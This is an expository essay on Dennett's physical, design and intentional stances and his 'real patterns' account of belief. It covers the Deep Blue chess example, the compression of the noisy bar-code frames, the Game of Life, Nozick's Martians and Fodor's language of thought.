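# The Intentional, Design and Physical Stances and the Reality of Higher-Level Patterns

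## The three ways of predicting a system

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett named three strategies for predicting what a system will do: the physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance. In the physical stance, a person makes predictions from the system's physical make-up and the laws of nature. In the design stance, they skip the physics and assume that the system will behave as designed. In the intentional stance, they treat the system as a rational agent, attribute beliefs and desires to it, and predict that it will act on them sensibly.

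Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) presented the scheme with a chess-playing computer as its main example. His *True Believers* (1981) developed it into a theory of what it is to have a belief. The book *The Intentional Stance* (1987) reprinted that essay with others, and *Real Patterns* (1991) took up critics' recurring question of whether beliefs, understood this way, really exist.

Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, define intentionality as aboutness, a technical sense unrelated to doing something "on purpose". A belief about icebergs has this property, and an iceberg does not. Medieval philosophers coined the term from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming at something, and in the 19th century Franz Brentano revived it as the mark that divides the mental from the physical. Aboutness is an odd relation because a person can want a two-ton diamond even though no such thing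 exists. Also, someone who hopes that Jones will marry his sister need not hope that the Mad Strangler will marry her, even if Jones is the Mad Strangler. The Jones case matters for prediction because what people do depends on how they take things to be, which cannot be determined from a list of the objects around them.

### One chess computer, three predictions

An opponent of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, might want to know the machine's next move.

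To predict the computer's move from the physical stance, the opponent would need to know the state of all its hardware, which included 30 processors and 480 special chess chips (Hsu 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). He would then trace the effects of the last input through the circuits until a move came out. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be a pointless and herculean labour. It would work even for a machine with a broken part, since broken parts also obey the laws of physics. The method fails only where the predictor has the physical facts wrong, but there are far too many facts to trace in practice. People therefore mostly keep the physical stance for breakdowns with simple causes, such as a computer that does not respond because it is unplugged or full of flood water.

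The design stance takes much less work than the physical stance, at least for simple things. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at the outside of it, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. They just assume that it keeps roughly accurate time and rings at the hour set on the dial. For a more precise prediction, they can go down a level to the gears and still ignore what metal the gears are made of. They have to go back to physics only if, in Dennett's example, somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium.

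Predicting Deep Blue's moves from the design stance requires knowing its program. Hsu, who designed the chips, describes a method that goes back to Claude Shannon in 1949. The machine looks at its possible moves, the replies to them, and so on to a limited depth. An evaluation function scores the position at the end of each line by roughly how many pawns ahead the machine is. The program then works backwards. A position gets the highest value among the positions that can follow it if it is the machine's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's. Suppose move A allows replies worth +3 and −1 to the machine, and move B allows replies worth +1 and 0. The opponent would answer A with the reply worth −1 and B with the reply worth 0, so the machine plays B.

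Anyone who has the program could in principle do the same calculation. But Deep Blue searched close to 40 billion positions for each move, and a single position could take up to 40,000 computer instructions. At one instruction a second, each move would take something like 50 million years. The prediction also assumes that every part works, so it would fail if a chip broke. And it would go out of date, since the team changed the weights in the evaluation function between games. If the program has a fault, someone who follows the code line by line will predict the fault's effects correctly, but someone who goes by what the programmers meant the code to do will not.

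In 1971 Dennett judged that the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A human opponent can instead look for the best move and expect the machine to play it. This requires some knowledge of the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules, and the information the machine has. It takes a good player a few minutes. Besides assuming that the machine works as designed, the player must assume that the design is good enough to find the best move. The method usually doesn't single out one move. Dennett reckons that perhaps half a dozen legal moves have any merit in a typical position, and in a later footnote he says that the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety percent of legal moves.

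This kind of prediction fails when the system makes a foolish move, as Deep Blue once did. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, describes the move to Foo (2014) in the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. Near the end of the first game, which it was losing, the machine had been calculating a move that would hold out as long as possible. At the last second, a bug made it play a random move instead, which was very bad. Campbell heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night trying to work out the logic of the move. He thinks Kasparov came away overestimating the machine and therefore resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn.

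Kasparov, through his aide Mig Greengard, called this ridiculous and denied that the move had affected him. According to Greengard, Kasparov set a trap in the second game of a kind that computers always fell for, but Deep Blue avoided it with a very strong move. Kasparov then could not believe that such a machine would leave him a draw, so he did not look for one. If Greengard is right, Kasparov made two wrong predictions. The first was a rough design-stance prediction that Deep Blue would fall for the trap as other chess programs did, and the second was an intentional-stance prediction that credited it with too much rationality.

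No single stance is the correct one to take towards a chess computer. Dennett points out that the same person can, without contradiction, take the intentional stance when playing against it, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it.

### How to attribute beliefs and desires

In chess the rules set the goals, but elsewhere the predictor has to work them out. People routinely do this with one another, mostly without noticing. Philosophers use the term "folk psychology" for this practice of explaining and predicting people by their beliefs, desires and intentions. Dennett accepts that it also serves other purposes, such as empathy, but thinks these depend on its power to predict.

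*True Believers* describes the intentional stance as a procedure. The predictor decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what desires it ought to have. The predictor then expects it to do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true.

The rule for beliefs is to attribute to a system all the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. People normally come to know about what they have seen and heard, and we presume this so strongly that a man who was wide awake when he watched someone load a gun will have trouble convincing anyone that he did not know it was loaded. The rule includes interests because people do not learn everything their experience makes available. Few people leave a room knowing the ratio of spectacle-wearers to trouser-wearers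 in it, though they could easily have counted. Dennett admits that the rule still attributes slightly too many beliefs, since people forget things.

The first rule also yields only true beliefs, so a false belief needs a special explanation. Suppose a man believes that there is a snake on the next barstool, and there is none. Exposure to the barstool cannot explain his belief, so the predictor has to say what did, such as a trick of the light, a hallucination or a lie. Most of the other beliefs in the explanation will be true. The man may correctly believe that he seems to see a snake, that he is in a bar and that the stool is less than a yard away. Similarly, someone who believes a falsehood because Jones told him so may be right that Jones said it, that Jones is clever and that Jones meant no deceit. Dennett guesses that less than a tenth of a person's beliefs fall outside the first rule,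 though he doubts that anyone could count beliefs. Requiring an explanation also stops the predictor from attributing false beliefs at will, which could make any behaviour look rational after the fact and would predict nothing.

One attributes desires in the same way as beliefs, starting with the basic ones, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, which need no further reason. One then adds desires for whatever the system believes is good for it or is the best means to its other ends. Strange or self-destructive desires need a special explanation, as false beliefs do. Language makes very specific desires possible and sometimes forces people to have them. For example, one could not attribute a wish for a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy to a creature that could not ask for it.

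To predict what a system will do from its beliefs and desires, one first assumes that it is perfectly rational, then lowers that estimate where it falls short. For example, a mouse that sees a cat at the left mousehole and cheese at the right one believes that they are there. It wants to eat and not be eaten, so one predicts that it will go right. Dennett remarks that this prediction does not depend on experiments with mazes.

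Dennett concedes that the intentional stance is circular, because the predictor infers beliefs from behaviour by assuming desires, and desires from behaviour by assuming beliefs. The creature's need to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well all constrain these inferences.

### What counts as an intentional system

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He added that such a system need not really have beliefs, and that one could call the ascribed states "belief-analogues" without changing the predictions. By 1981 he defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity, and he made the much bolder claim that any such system is a believer in the fullest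 sense of the word.

One objection is that everything would qualify as an intentional system. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room, which we could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett excludes it because the description adds no predictive power. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

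A thermostat is harder to exclude, and Dennett accepts it as the simplest case. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* spells out the description, in which the thermostat wants the room at 65 degrees, perceives that it is colder, and closes the switch because it thinks that doing so will warm the room. But Dennett says that the concepts of heat and boiler are too specific to include in its beliefs. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment, so at most it can believe that some A is too F.

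The device's beliefs become more definite as it gains more ways of sensing the room and responding to it. If it could also see occupants shivering, use geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy its own fuel, its inner workings would suit fewer and fewer other jobs. Eventually, the only practicable interpretation of its states would be that they are about heat in this room.

Bennett would require more than successful prediction before we say that a system wants something. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and a physiologist will probably find nothing common to these behaviours that is absent from the rest of what the animal does. Their shared goal unites them. A thermostat has one input and one switch, so a mechanical description captures everything it does, and saying that it wants something adds nothing. This seems a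 fair test of when it is useful to describe a system as having wants, though failing the test does not show that the description is false.

Others object that any aboutness a thermostat or a chess computer has is derived from the people who build and use it, as the meaning of ink marks comes from writers and readers. On this view, only minds have original intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland find the contrast persuasive but say it is not really an argument. The approach they consider most promising denies that human mental states have any such special kind of aboutness.

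### One design stance or two

In the case of the faulty program, a predictor could go by the code or by what the programmers meant. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) finds that the design stance itself is similarly unclear about whether designers' intentions matter. Dennett argues that they are irrelevant to what a thing is for, since people buy old flat-irons as doorstops and could anchor a boat with a mainframe computer. Yet he describes the chess computer by how its makers designed it, and he calls natural selection "Mother Nature", a designer whose reasons biologists can reconstruct.

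They propose accepting two design stances. In the *teleological design stance*, the predictor assigns a purpose to the thing and functions to its parts, without mentioning a designer. (Research on infants uses "teleological stance" differently, to mean predicting actions from their goals.) In the *intentional designer stance*, the predictor assumes that another agent assigned the purpose and functions, and takes the intentional stance towards that agent.

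People judge an object's function both by what it does and by what its designer intended. After an explosion in a gas tank, engineers may conclude that a sparking switch functioned as a detonator without supposing that anyone designed it to be one. The designer's intentions matter more in the case of certain Babylonian vessels containing iron and copper. Based on what the vessels could do well, one would take them for batteries. A rival hypothesis is that they held sacred scrolls, and arguing for it requires citing the makers' belief that the metals protected the scrolls from divine terror. Some psychologists, such as Kelemen and Carey (2007), define an artefact as something that a designer intentionally created to fulfil a function.

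The split changes the order of the stances. Dennett's three stances seemed to assume progressively more, with the design stance adding purposes to physics and the intentional stance adding beliefs and rationality. The four stances can still be ordered by how much they assume, but the intentional designer stance now comes at the top, because it assumes both that the thing has a purpose and that a second, rational agent designed it.

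The ladder no longer works as a guide to which stance to try next. When a prediction from the teleological design stance fails, one can either turn to physics or reason about the designer. For example, an online program that prompts a European customer for both a country and a state seems irrational, and the sensible next step is to consider what its designer believed about addresses.

The split helps with some criticisms but not others. Matthew Ratcliffe argued that the design stance always depends on the intentional stance, because design requires a designer. Vermaas and colleagues can answer that this holds only when the predictor refers to a designer. Lynne Rudder Baker objected that the design stance cannot account for malfunction without collapsing into another stance. If calling a part faulty refers to somebody's intentions, it collapses into the intentional stance, and if it states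 a fact independent of intentions, it collapses into the physical stance. Vermaas and colleagues concede that she could raise this dilemma against both of their design stances. They also mention the simpler option of keeping three basic stances and treating the intentional designer stance as a compound of two of them. That seems better, since other compounds are easy to think of. For example, one might take the design stance towards both a beaver's dam and the beaver.

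### Are beliefs real?

Someone could accept this account of prediction and still doubt that the mouse, or the chess champion, has any beliefs. Dennett compares five positions on whether beliefs are real, from the most realist to the least. Jerry Fodor's inner-state realism holds that beliefs are structures in the brain, formulae in a "language of thought", which help to cause behaviour. Donald Davidson's interpretivism holds that beliefs are real, and that someone has a belief if they can be correctly interpreted as having it. Dennett's own mild realism holds that beliefs are real as patterns in behaviour, whether or not separate inner states match them. These patterns allow the behaviour to be described more briefly than by listing every detail. Richard Rorty thinks the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders. Paul Churchland's eliminativism holds that there are no beliefs and that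 a better science will replace talk of them.

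## Beliefs as patterns that compress behaviour

Before *Real Patterns*, Dennett had compared beliefs to centres of gravity. An object's centre of gravity is a point with no mass or colour, and nobody could find it by cutting the object open. But it is useful for prediction. A bookcase, for example, will tip over once the vertical line through its centre of gravity falls outside its base. Dennett suggested that beliefs are abstract objects of the same sort, which people talk about because doing so makes behaviour easy to predict.

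Two philosophers objected for opposite reasons. Peter Smith called centres of gravity useful fictions. He said it is strictly false that the Earth and the Moon attract each other as two points, though the approximation is good enough for many calculations. He added that Dennett could not want beliefs to be fictions of this kind, since Dennett held that the pattern in people's actions is real. Fred Dretske called himself a realist about centres of gravity. The Earth pulls on every part of the Moon, but the sum of those forces acts through a point. Dennett joked that the two criticisms cancel out, then admitted that he had more explaining to do.

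Dennett compares centres of gravity with two other points that are defined just as precisely. One is the centre of population of the United States, which has as many inhabitants to its north as to its south, and as many to its east as to its west. The other is "Dennett's lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. Someone who doubts that abstract objects exist should doubt all three equally, so this doubt can't explain what is wrong with the lost sock centre in particular. Dennett thinks the difference is that centres of gravity help scientists to represent real forces, whereas the lost sock centre is useless to any theory. The centre of population seems to fall in between. Dennett doubts that it has any scientific value, but he is sure that it has moved west in ten years, which summarises something about where Americans live.

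"Useful" is a vague standard, so Dennett makes it more exact with the idea of a pattern. He claims only that his view of beliefs may well be right, because a parallel view is demonstrably right about simpler things, the simplest of which are rows of dots.

### Six pictures of one bar code

*Real Patterns* contains six small pictures, which Dennett calls frames A to F. His program printed each frame as ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white to make five black bars, and added noise by switching some of the dots at random. Bedau and Humphreys (2008), who reprint the paper in their anthology *Emergence*, give the noise as 25% in frames A and C, 10% in B, 1% in D, 33% in E and 50% in F. Dennett calls the underlying pattern "bar code" and says it appears in every frame except F, where readers have to take his word that he used the same program.

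The simplest way to send one of these frames as a string of bits is a bit map, which gives the colour of every dot in turn and always takes 900 bits. The alternative is to send the rule for bar code, followed by a list of the dots that break it. For frame D, Dennett's list begins with dots 57 and 88.

How much this saves depends on how the sender lists the exceptions. Writing a number up to 900 takes ten bits. About nine dots in frame D break the rule, so its list takes about 90 bits. Frame B has about 90 exceptions, so its list would take 900 bits, as many as the bit map, and frame A's would take 2,250. Taken literally, Dennett's way of listing exceptions therefore uses fewer bits than the bit map only for frame D.

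A much shorter code is possible because the order of the exceptions does not matter. The two friends could number all the possible sets of exceptions in advance, then send only the number of the right set. There are about 10²¹ ways to choose nine dots out of 900, so 70 bits are enough to identify one.

Information theory gives the limit for codes of this kind. In the best code, an event with probability P costs log₂(1/P) bits, so rare events cost more than common ones. At 1% noise, each exception costs 6.6 bits and each ordinary dot about 0.015. The average cost per dot at a noise rate p is the binary entropy:

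H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that no code can have a shorter average length than the entropy (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Entropy to Epiplexity*). For a frame of 900 dots, the exceptions therefore take about 900 × H(p) bits to encode.

| Frame | Noise | Exceptions (average) | Bits at ten per exception | Bits in the best code | Saving over the bit map |
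|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 | 478 |
| A, C | 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 | 0 |

The rule itself also takes some bits. For frame F, those bits make the description slightly longer than the bit map, as Dennett says. For frame E, the description is shorter than the bit map only if the rule takes fewer than 77 bits, and "ten black, ten white, repeat" should easily fit within that limit in a suitable code.

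With slightly more noise, whether there is a bar code would depend on how much data there is. At 40% noise, the exceptions would take 874 bits, a saving of 26. If the rule took 30 bits, a single frame would contain no bar code by this measure. But ten such frames would save 260 bits, and the sender has to state the rule only once. Dennett could accept this, since he describes a frame as a window on a much larger world of data. It would also make sense for people, since a slight preference for window seats might be impossible to tell from chance in a week of someone's train journeys but obvious in ten years of them.

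On this account, data can be more or less patterned. The website Geometry Matters reproduces a similar test by Tyler Millhouse, which uses six images of a checkerboard with increasing amounts of noise. Each image takes up 65 kilobytes uncompressed, and the compressed sizes, from least to most noisy, are 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

### When is a pattern real?

Dennett takes his criterion for real patterns from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series of numbers as random if the shortest program that produces it is about as long as the series itself. A series that is not random has a pattern, so it can be described more briefly than by listing every number. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if such a description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

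This is a demanding standard, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long strings. By Finzi and colleagues' counting argument, the chance that a random string of bits has a description at least c bits shorter than itself is less than 1 in 2ᶜ. So fewer than one in a thousand possible 900-dot frames can be shortened by ten bits, and fewer than one in 10¹⁵ by fifty. A regularity that shortens a frame by a hundred bits is almost certainly not due to chance.

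Giving a frame a name, such as the letter F, doesn't show that it has a real pattern, even though the sender can transmit the letter in a few bits. If it did, every frame would have a real pattern. Dennett explains in a footnote that a system of description has to work for any frame, not just these six. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, and naming them all would require names of up to 900 bits, as long as the bit map. Even if the sender only ever intends to send these six, the receiver needs a book that shows which picture goes with which letter, and writing that book as bit maps takes 5,400 bits.

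A subtler way to cheat is to invent a language in which frame F is a basic word. Finzi and colleagues note that changing the language changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the data. This hardly matters for a very long series, but it might for a single frame, since the fixed number could exceed 900. The criterion therefore needs a reasonably neutral language, chosen before anyone looks at the data.

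The phrase "whether or not anyone can concoct it" also raises a problem for frame F. In another footnote, Dennett points out that a computer's random-number generator does not produce truly random numbers. A short program generates them, and anyone with that program and its starting number can reproduce them. Dennett used pseudo-random noise in his frames. A description of frame F could therefore consist of the bar-code rule, the noise rate, the generator and its starting number. This would reproduce every dot, and for a large enough frame it would be far shorter than the bit map.

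By the letter of the criterion, a large version of frame F has a real pattern, because a short description of it exists. But Dennett also says that a pattern is by definition something one could recognise, and that there is something self-contradictory about an "indiscernible pattern". If the generator were good enough, nobody could find the short description by studying the dots, so the frame would meet the criterion but not the definition. The bit counts in the table assume that the noise is really random, or at least that nobody has the generator's starting number.

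The criterion also provides no general test for the absence of a pattern. A shorter description of a series shows that it has a pattern. But no program can compute the length of the shortest description for every series, so failing to find a pattern, even after a long search, does not prove that there is none.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, raises the different objection that compression depends too much on the noise. Suppose a structure in the world causes pattern P in some data, and the same data also fit a pattern Q, which has no particular cause. In the first experiment, P gives the shorter description. The experimenter then keeps the structure fixed and changes the other causes until Q gives the shorter description. The compression criterion would now favour Q, though the structure still causes P.

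This seems right as a criticism of anyone who uses compression to discover which patterns have a cause of their own, which is what McAllister means by "real". Dennett's criterion is about the data, and he would probably accept the consequence, since he does not want to say that bar code is there in frame F, even though the same program produced all six frames. The consequence is harder to accept for beliefs. A man in a delirium may behave so erratically that attributing beliefs to him predicts nothing. By Dennett's criterion, there would then be no pattern of belief in his behaviour, even if he still knew where he lived. Someone who thinks he still knows must look for the belief in his past behaviour, in what he would do if he recovered, or inside his head.

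So far, the sender has reproduced each frame exactly, but people often want less. If the message is "bar code with 25% noise", frames A and C count as the same, because it doesn't matter which dots are wrong. That message takes a few dozen bits at most. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a later book by Dennett, points out that it is much easier to reproduce the statistics of noise than a particular example of it. For instance, one can model the tossing of a coin by tossing a coin. Dennett adds that sometimes people want to remove the noise entirely, as a copy-editor does with spelling mistakes.

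Talk about beliefs nearly always leaves out detail in this way. "She wants to catch the 8.15", for example, does not specify her footsteps. Dennett uses an artificial world whose physics is completely known to examine what we gain and lose by leaving out so much.

### The Game of Life

The mathematician John Horton Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It has no players. It consists of a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. Time advances in ticks, and each cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. With any other number, it will be off.

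If three cells in a row are on and no other cells nearby are, the two end cells each have one neighbour on, so they go off. The middle cell has two, so it stays on. The cells directly above and below it each have three, so they come on. The row becomes a column, and one tick later it becomes a row again.

That rule determines everything that happens in this world, so someone who knows which cells are on now can work out the state of the grid at any later time without error. *Emergence, causation and storytelling* (2016) compares this person to Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of the whole universe and calculates its future from the laws of physics. In Dennett's terms, the physical stance towards Life gives perfect predictions, but working them out is very slow.

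The best-known configuration in Life is the glider, a group of five cells that changes shape at each tick. After four ticks it has its original shape again, one cell further down and one further right. To find where a lone glider will be after 400 ticks, one could apply the rule to the 25 cells in and around it at every tick, for a total of 10,000 applications. Or one could divide 400 by four and conclude that it will be 100 cells further down and 100 further right.

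The shortcut changes which objects we describe. In the physics of Life, cells stay where they are and only turn on and off, whereas a glider moves, remains the same glider after all its cells have changed, and can cease to exist. Another small configuration, the eater, can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Dennett compares this way of describing Life to the design stance, because one can build larger things from gliders and eaters.

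Predicting the movement of whole gliders instead of individual cells introduces a new way of being wrong. A stray cell left over from an earlier collision can break up a glider, so the prediction that the glider will be 100 cells further on is true only if nothing gets in the way. A prediction from the physical stance needs no such condition, because it is calculated from every cell, including the stray one.

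Removing a glider from the path of an eater changes the later history of the grid, and one can often say how without calculating the cells. *Emergence Explained* calls gliders epiphenomenal, meaning that they are a by-product with no effects of their own, because the rules only turn cells on and off and none of them mentions gliders. That is true of the rules, but it does not settle whether gliders have effects.

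Dennett makes the same reply about beliefs, and argues that anyone who finds such a predictive pattern has found a causal power. In his example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window should draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will believe that there is a free lunch. Changing the colour or the lettering will make less difference than changing what people take the sign to mean. An experimenter could test these predictions by varying one thing at a time. It does not follow that the belief has effects beyond those of the physics. The same is true of a glider, but few people would want to explain how an eater consumes one by listing the cells.

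### From gliders to a chess player

One can build a computer from enough gliders and eaters. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of instructions, and a universal Turing machine can run the program of any other. In 1991 Dennett could report only a proof that such a machine was possible in Life. He based his estimate of its size on William Poundstone's calculation that a computer that could also reproduce itself would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and someone far enough away to see all of it would see a hazy glow like a galaxy. A machine that only computes could be smaller.

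People have since built such machines. Rendell, in *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life*, describes one from 2000 with a short tape and three symbols, a universal one from 2010, and a later version that builds more tape as it runs. The machine stores each symbol as a few gliders trapped between streams of other gliders that keep knocking them back. According to ConwayLife's *Universal computer*, Paul Chapman had already built a different type of universal computer in 2002.

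Someone who knows that Rendell's machine is a Turing machine can predict its next step without tracking gliders. They look up the current symbol and the machine's current state in its table, which gives the symbol to write, the new state and the direction in which to move. In the original machine, the gliders that encode one row of the table go round a loop that takes 240 ticks, so this one look-up replaces at least 240 ticks of calculation for the whole grid. Debris can still break the machine, as it can break a glider. There is also a new risk that the observer has the wrong key for translating gliders into symbols, and so reads a group of gliders as a 1 when it is really a 0 or part of the machine's mechanism.

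A universal Turing machine can run a chess program, and Dennett's last step is to take the intentional stance toward that program. An observer who knows how gliders represent chess moves can ignore the tapes and tables, work out White's best move, and predict that the stream of gliders representing it will appear. The intentional stance adds the risk that the program plays badly, as Deep Blue did with its random move.

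Dennett compares the effort of finding a good chess move in one's head with that of tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. Tracking the cells would take about 10¹⁸ applications of the rule. This figure is surely too low, because at 240 ticks or more per step, a few hundred thousand ticks would allow little more than a thousand steps, and no decent chess program could choose a move in so few. The true saving in effort would therefore be much larger.

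But the chess description reduces the work of prediction, whereas the criterion for real patterns was about the length of a description. In Life, a list of the cells that are on at the start, together with Conway's rule, exactly describes the whole history of the grid. For a game that lasts 300,000 ticks, this is about 300,000 times shorter than a bit map of every tick. The chess description cannot reproduce the same data, since nobody could work out the state of trillions of cells from "queen takes bishop, check". *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) makes the related argument that Dennett's treatment of a high-level model as a compressed version of the system's fine-grained behaviour fits poorly with how data scientists work and undermines the usual justification for real patterns.

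Dennett could avoid part of the problem by choosing different data. Suppose the data are the moves in the machine's games, and the equivalent of the bit map is a record that picks out each move from all the legal ones. If the intentional stance rules out ninety percent of the legal moves, as Dennett reckons, it saves log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per move. That makes about 130 bits over forty moves by one side. But stating what good chess is could take thousands of bits, and each move that the stance wrongly ruled out would take some more. A single game may therefore be too short for the stance to save any bits overall. A thousand games would save about 130,000 bits before subtracting these extra bits, and the account of good chess would have to be written only once.

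This also seems the best way to apply the criterion to people. The data are what people do, described as actions rather than as movements of particles. The rule is that they do what makes sense given their beliefs and desires, and the noise is their mistakes and foolish acts. Stating all of someone's beliefs and desires would take many bits, but the same beliefs help to predict thousands of actions.

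The savings in work are just as large for people as for the galaxy of cells. Everyone knows that a man will duck if someone throws a brick at him, but nobody could work this out by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles. The predictions can also form long chains. In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines that the US secretary of state announces that he has been a paid agent of the KGB. Nothing like this has ever happened, but we can easily predict what would follow. The president would confer with the cabinet and relieve him of his duties, reporters would write about the news conference, editorials would comment on the reports, and readers would write letters about the editorials. We can make such predictions because they leave out the detail. Someone using the intentional stance cannot predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but may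 predict with great confidence that he will side with the unions against his own party.

### The Martians who need no beliefs

The intentional stance saves us work, but Robert Nozick objected to Dennett that a being who could easily do that work might have no use for the stance. Suppose there were Martians to whom we were as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They could follow every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance, without thinking of anyone as wanting to buy or sell. It seems that to them we would not be believers at all. Beliefs would then exist only relative to observers with limitations like ours.

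Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something "perfectly objective". In his example, a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, and the Martians predict every movement of his fingers on the telephone and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order in indefinitely many other ways, or someone else could have placed it, without changing what the market did next. Similarly, Dennett says, someone who does not realise that various devices could serve as an engine's spark plug has not understood how the engine works, even if they can describe its actual plug atom by atom.

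The Martians might not have to miss this pattern. They predict every event, and they could also find out what would have happened otherwise by rerunning the calculation with a few particles starting in different positions, so that the broker dials with his left hand. If they did this often enough, they would learn that a huge variety of movements lead to the same trade. So perfect prediction of what actually happens does not give them the pattern, but nothing prevents them from finding it. Dennett says that the pattern is describable only from the intentional stance. More accurately, it has a short description only from that stance, since the Martians could in principle go on listing the movements for ever.

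Nozick's conclusion still does not follow, because not needing a pattern is no evidence that it is absent. A Martian who has memorised the bit map of frame D can name the colour of every dot without the rule for bar code, but the frame still contains five black bars. Likewise, it is a fact about the market that all these movements lead to the same trade, and it would remain one even if every observer were clever enough to do without it.

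It is less clear whether the Martians would be worse off without this pattern, since people ignore many real patterns without losing anything. Dennett tries to show that they would be by imagining a Martian and a human competing at prediction. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She says that her caller is coming home early, within the hour, and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's prediction looks like magic to the Martian, who cannot understand how the human made it without knowing about the junction.

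A member of the audience in Oxford pointed out that the Martian could include the human in his calculations, and would then have predicted the human's prediction word for word and not be surprised by it. Dennett accepts this but answers that the Martian would still be baffled that such a poorly informed lump of matter had produced a true sentence.

Dennett's answer is stronger for a long run of predictions than for a single one. The Martian can trace the causes of each success separately, but if he stops there, he cannot explain why people who know so little predict one another correctly day after day, whatever happens on the roads. They succeed because the driver wants to get home with the wine and will adjust to most of what gets in his way. If the Martian runs his calculations again with different traffic, he may discover that the car nearly always arrives, and he will then have started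 to find the pattern himself. So he must either accept a long series of coincidences or come to see roughly what the human sees. Neither outcome supports the idea that beliefs exist only in the observer's interpretation.

Dennett notices another flaw in his story. A Martian who bets with a human treats him as having beliefs, such as the belief that a car is coming, and a desire to win. If the Martian can see this pattern in one human, he should see it in the rest. To fix this, Dennett suggests that the human might learn Martian and disguise himself as a Martian. But he also concludes that beings who observe, theorise and communicate must regard themselves as having beliefs, and so cannot lack the concept. This may be true of beings who argue with one another, but Dennett does not show that it is true of everything that predicts. A machine that only calculated the paths of particles would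 not need a view of itself. Dennett's reply to Nozick does not depend on the Martians having the concept of belief, since the pattern would be there even if they lacked it.

How much there is to gain from learning the pattern, however, depends on the observer. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with Life. An observer with unlimited computing power can run the rule, while one with limited power does better to learn what gliders and other objects do. They propose a measure, epiplexity, of how much structure an observer with a given amount of computing power can learn from some data. Roughly, it is the size of the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, among models the observer has time to run. On this measure, the same grid can contain a lot of structure for a human and very little beyond Conway's rule for a Martian.

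## Beliefs as states inside the system

Someone could accept that there is a pattern in the stockbroker's behaviour and still think that his beliefs are inside him rather than in the pattern. If he believes that General Motors shares are about to rise, this belief seems to be something in him that makes him pick up the telephone. Dennett compares this view to how people think about viruses. Whether someone has a virus is a fact about the inside of their body, and a doctor who goes by the symptoms is only making an educated guess. Similarly, either you believe there is milk in the fridge or you don't, and it seems that a good enough physiologist could find out which by examining your brain, even if you refused to say. Dennett doubts that any serious theorist holds quite so simple a view. Jerry Fodor's inner-state realism is a much more developed version of it.

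### Sentences in the head

In 1975 Fodor proposed that people think in a mental language, the language of thought. *Propositional Attitudes and the Language of Thought* (2020) divides his thesis into two claims. The first is that to believe it is raining is to stand in a certain relation to a symbol that means it is raining. The second is that such symbols have parts, as sentences do. In *The Language of Thought*, Crane stresses that the claim is literal, and that someone with a belief has a sentence with that content written in their head.

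The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* adds that the processes that operate on these sentences respond only to their form. Suppose a woman's head contains the sentences "if it is raining, the match is off" and "it is raining". A mechanism could produce "the match is off" by comparing the sentences' shapes, without access to their meanings. The rule it follows is valid, so the new belief will be true if the old ones were. If the new sentence then helps to keep her at home, her reason for staying there is also a cause of her staying. Much of the theory's appeal is that it explains how a physical thing could act for reasons.

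If beliefs were sentences in the head, that would also explain why folk psychology works. People talking about the woman's beliefs would be roughly describing the sentences in her head, and their predictions would sometimes fail because of slips and other accidents. Dennett compares this explanation to the program behind frames A to F. Anyone who looked at the program would find a perfect bar code, with the noise added afterwards.

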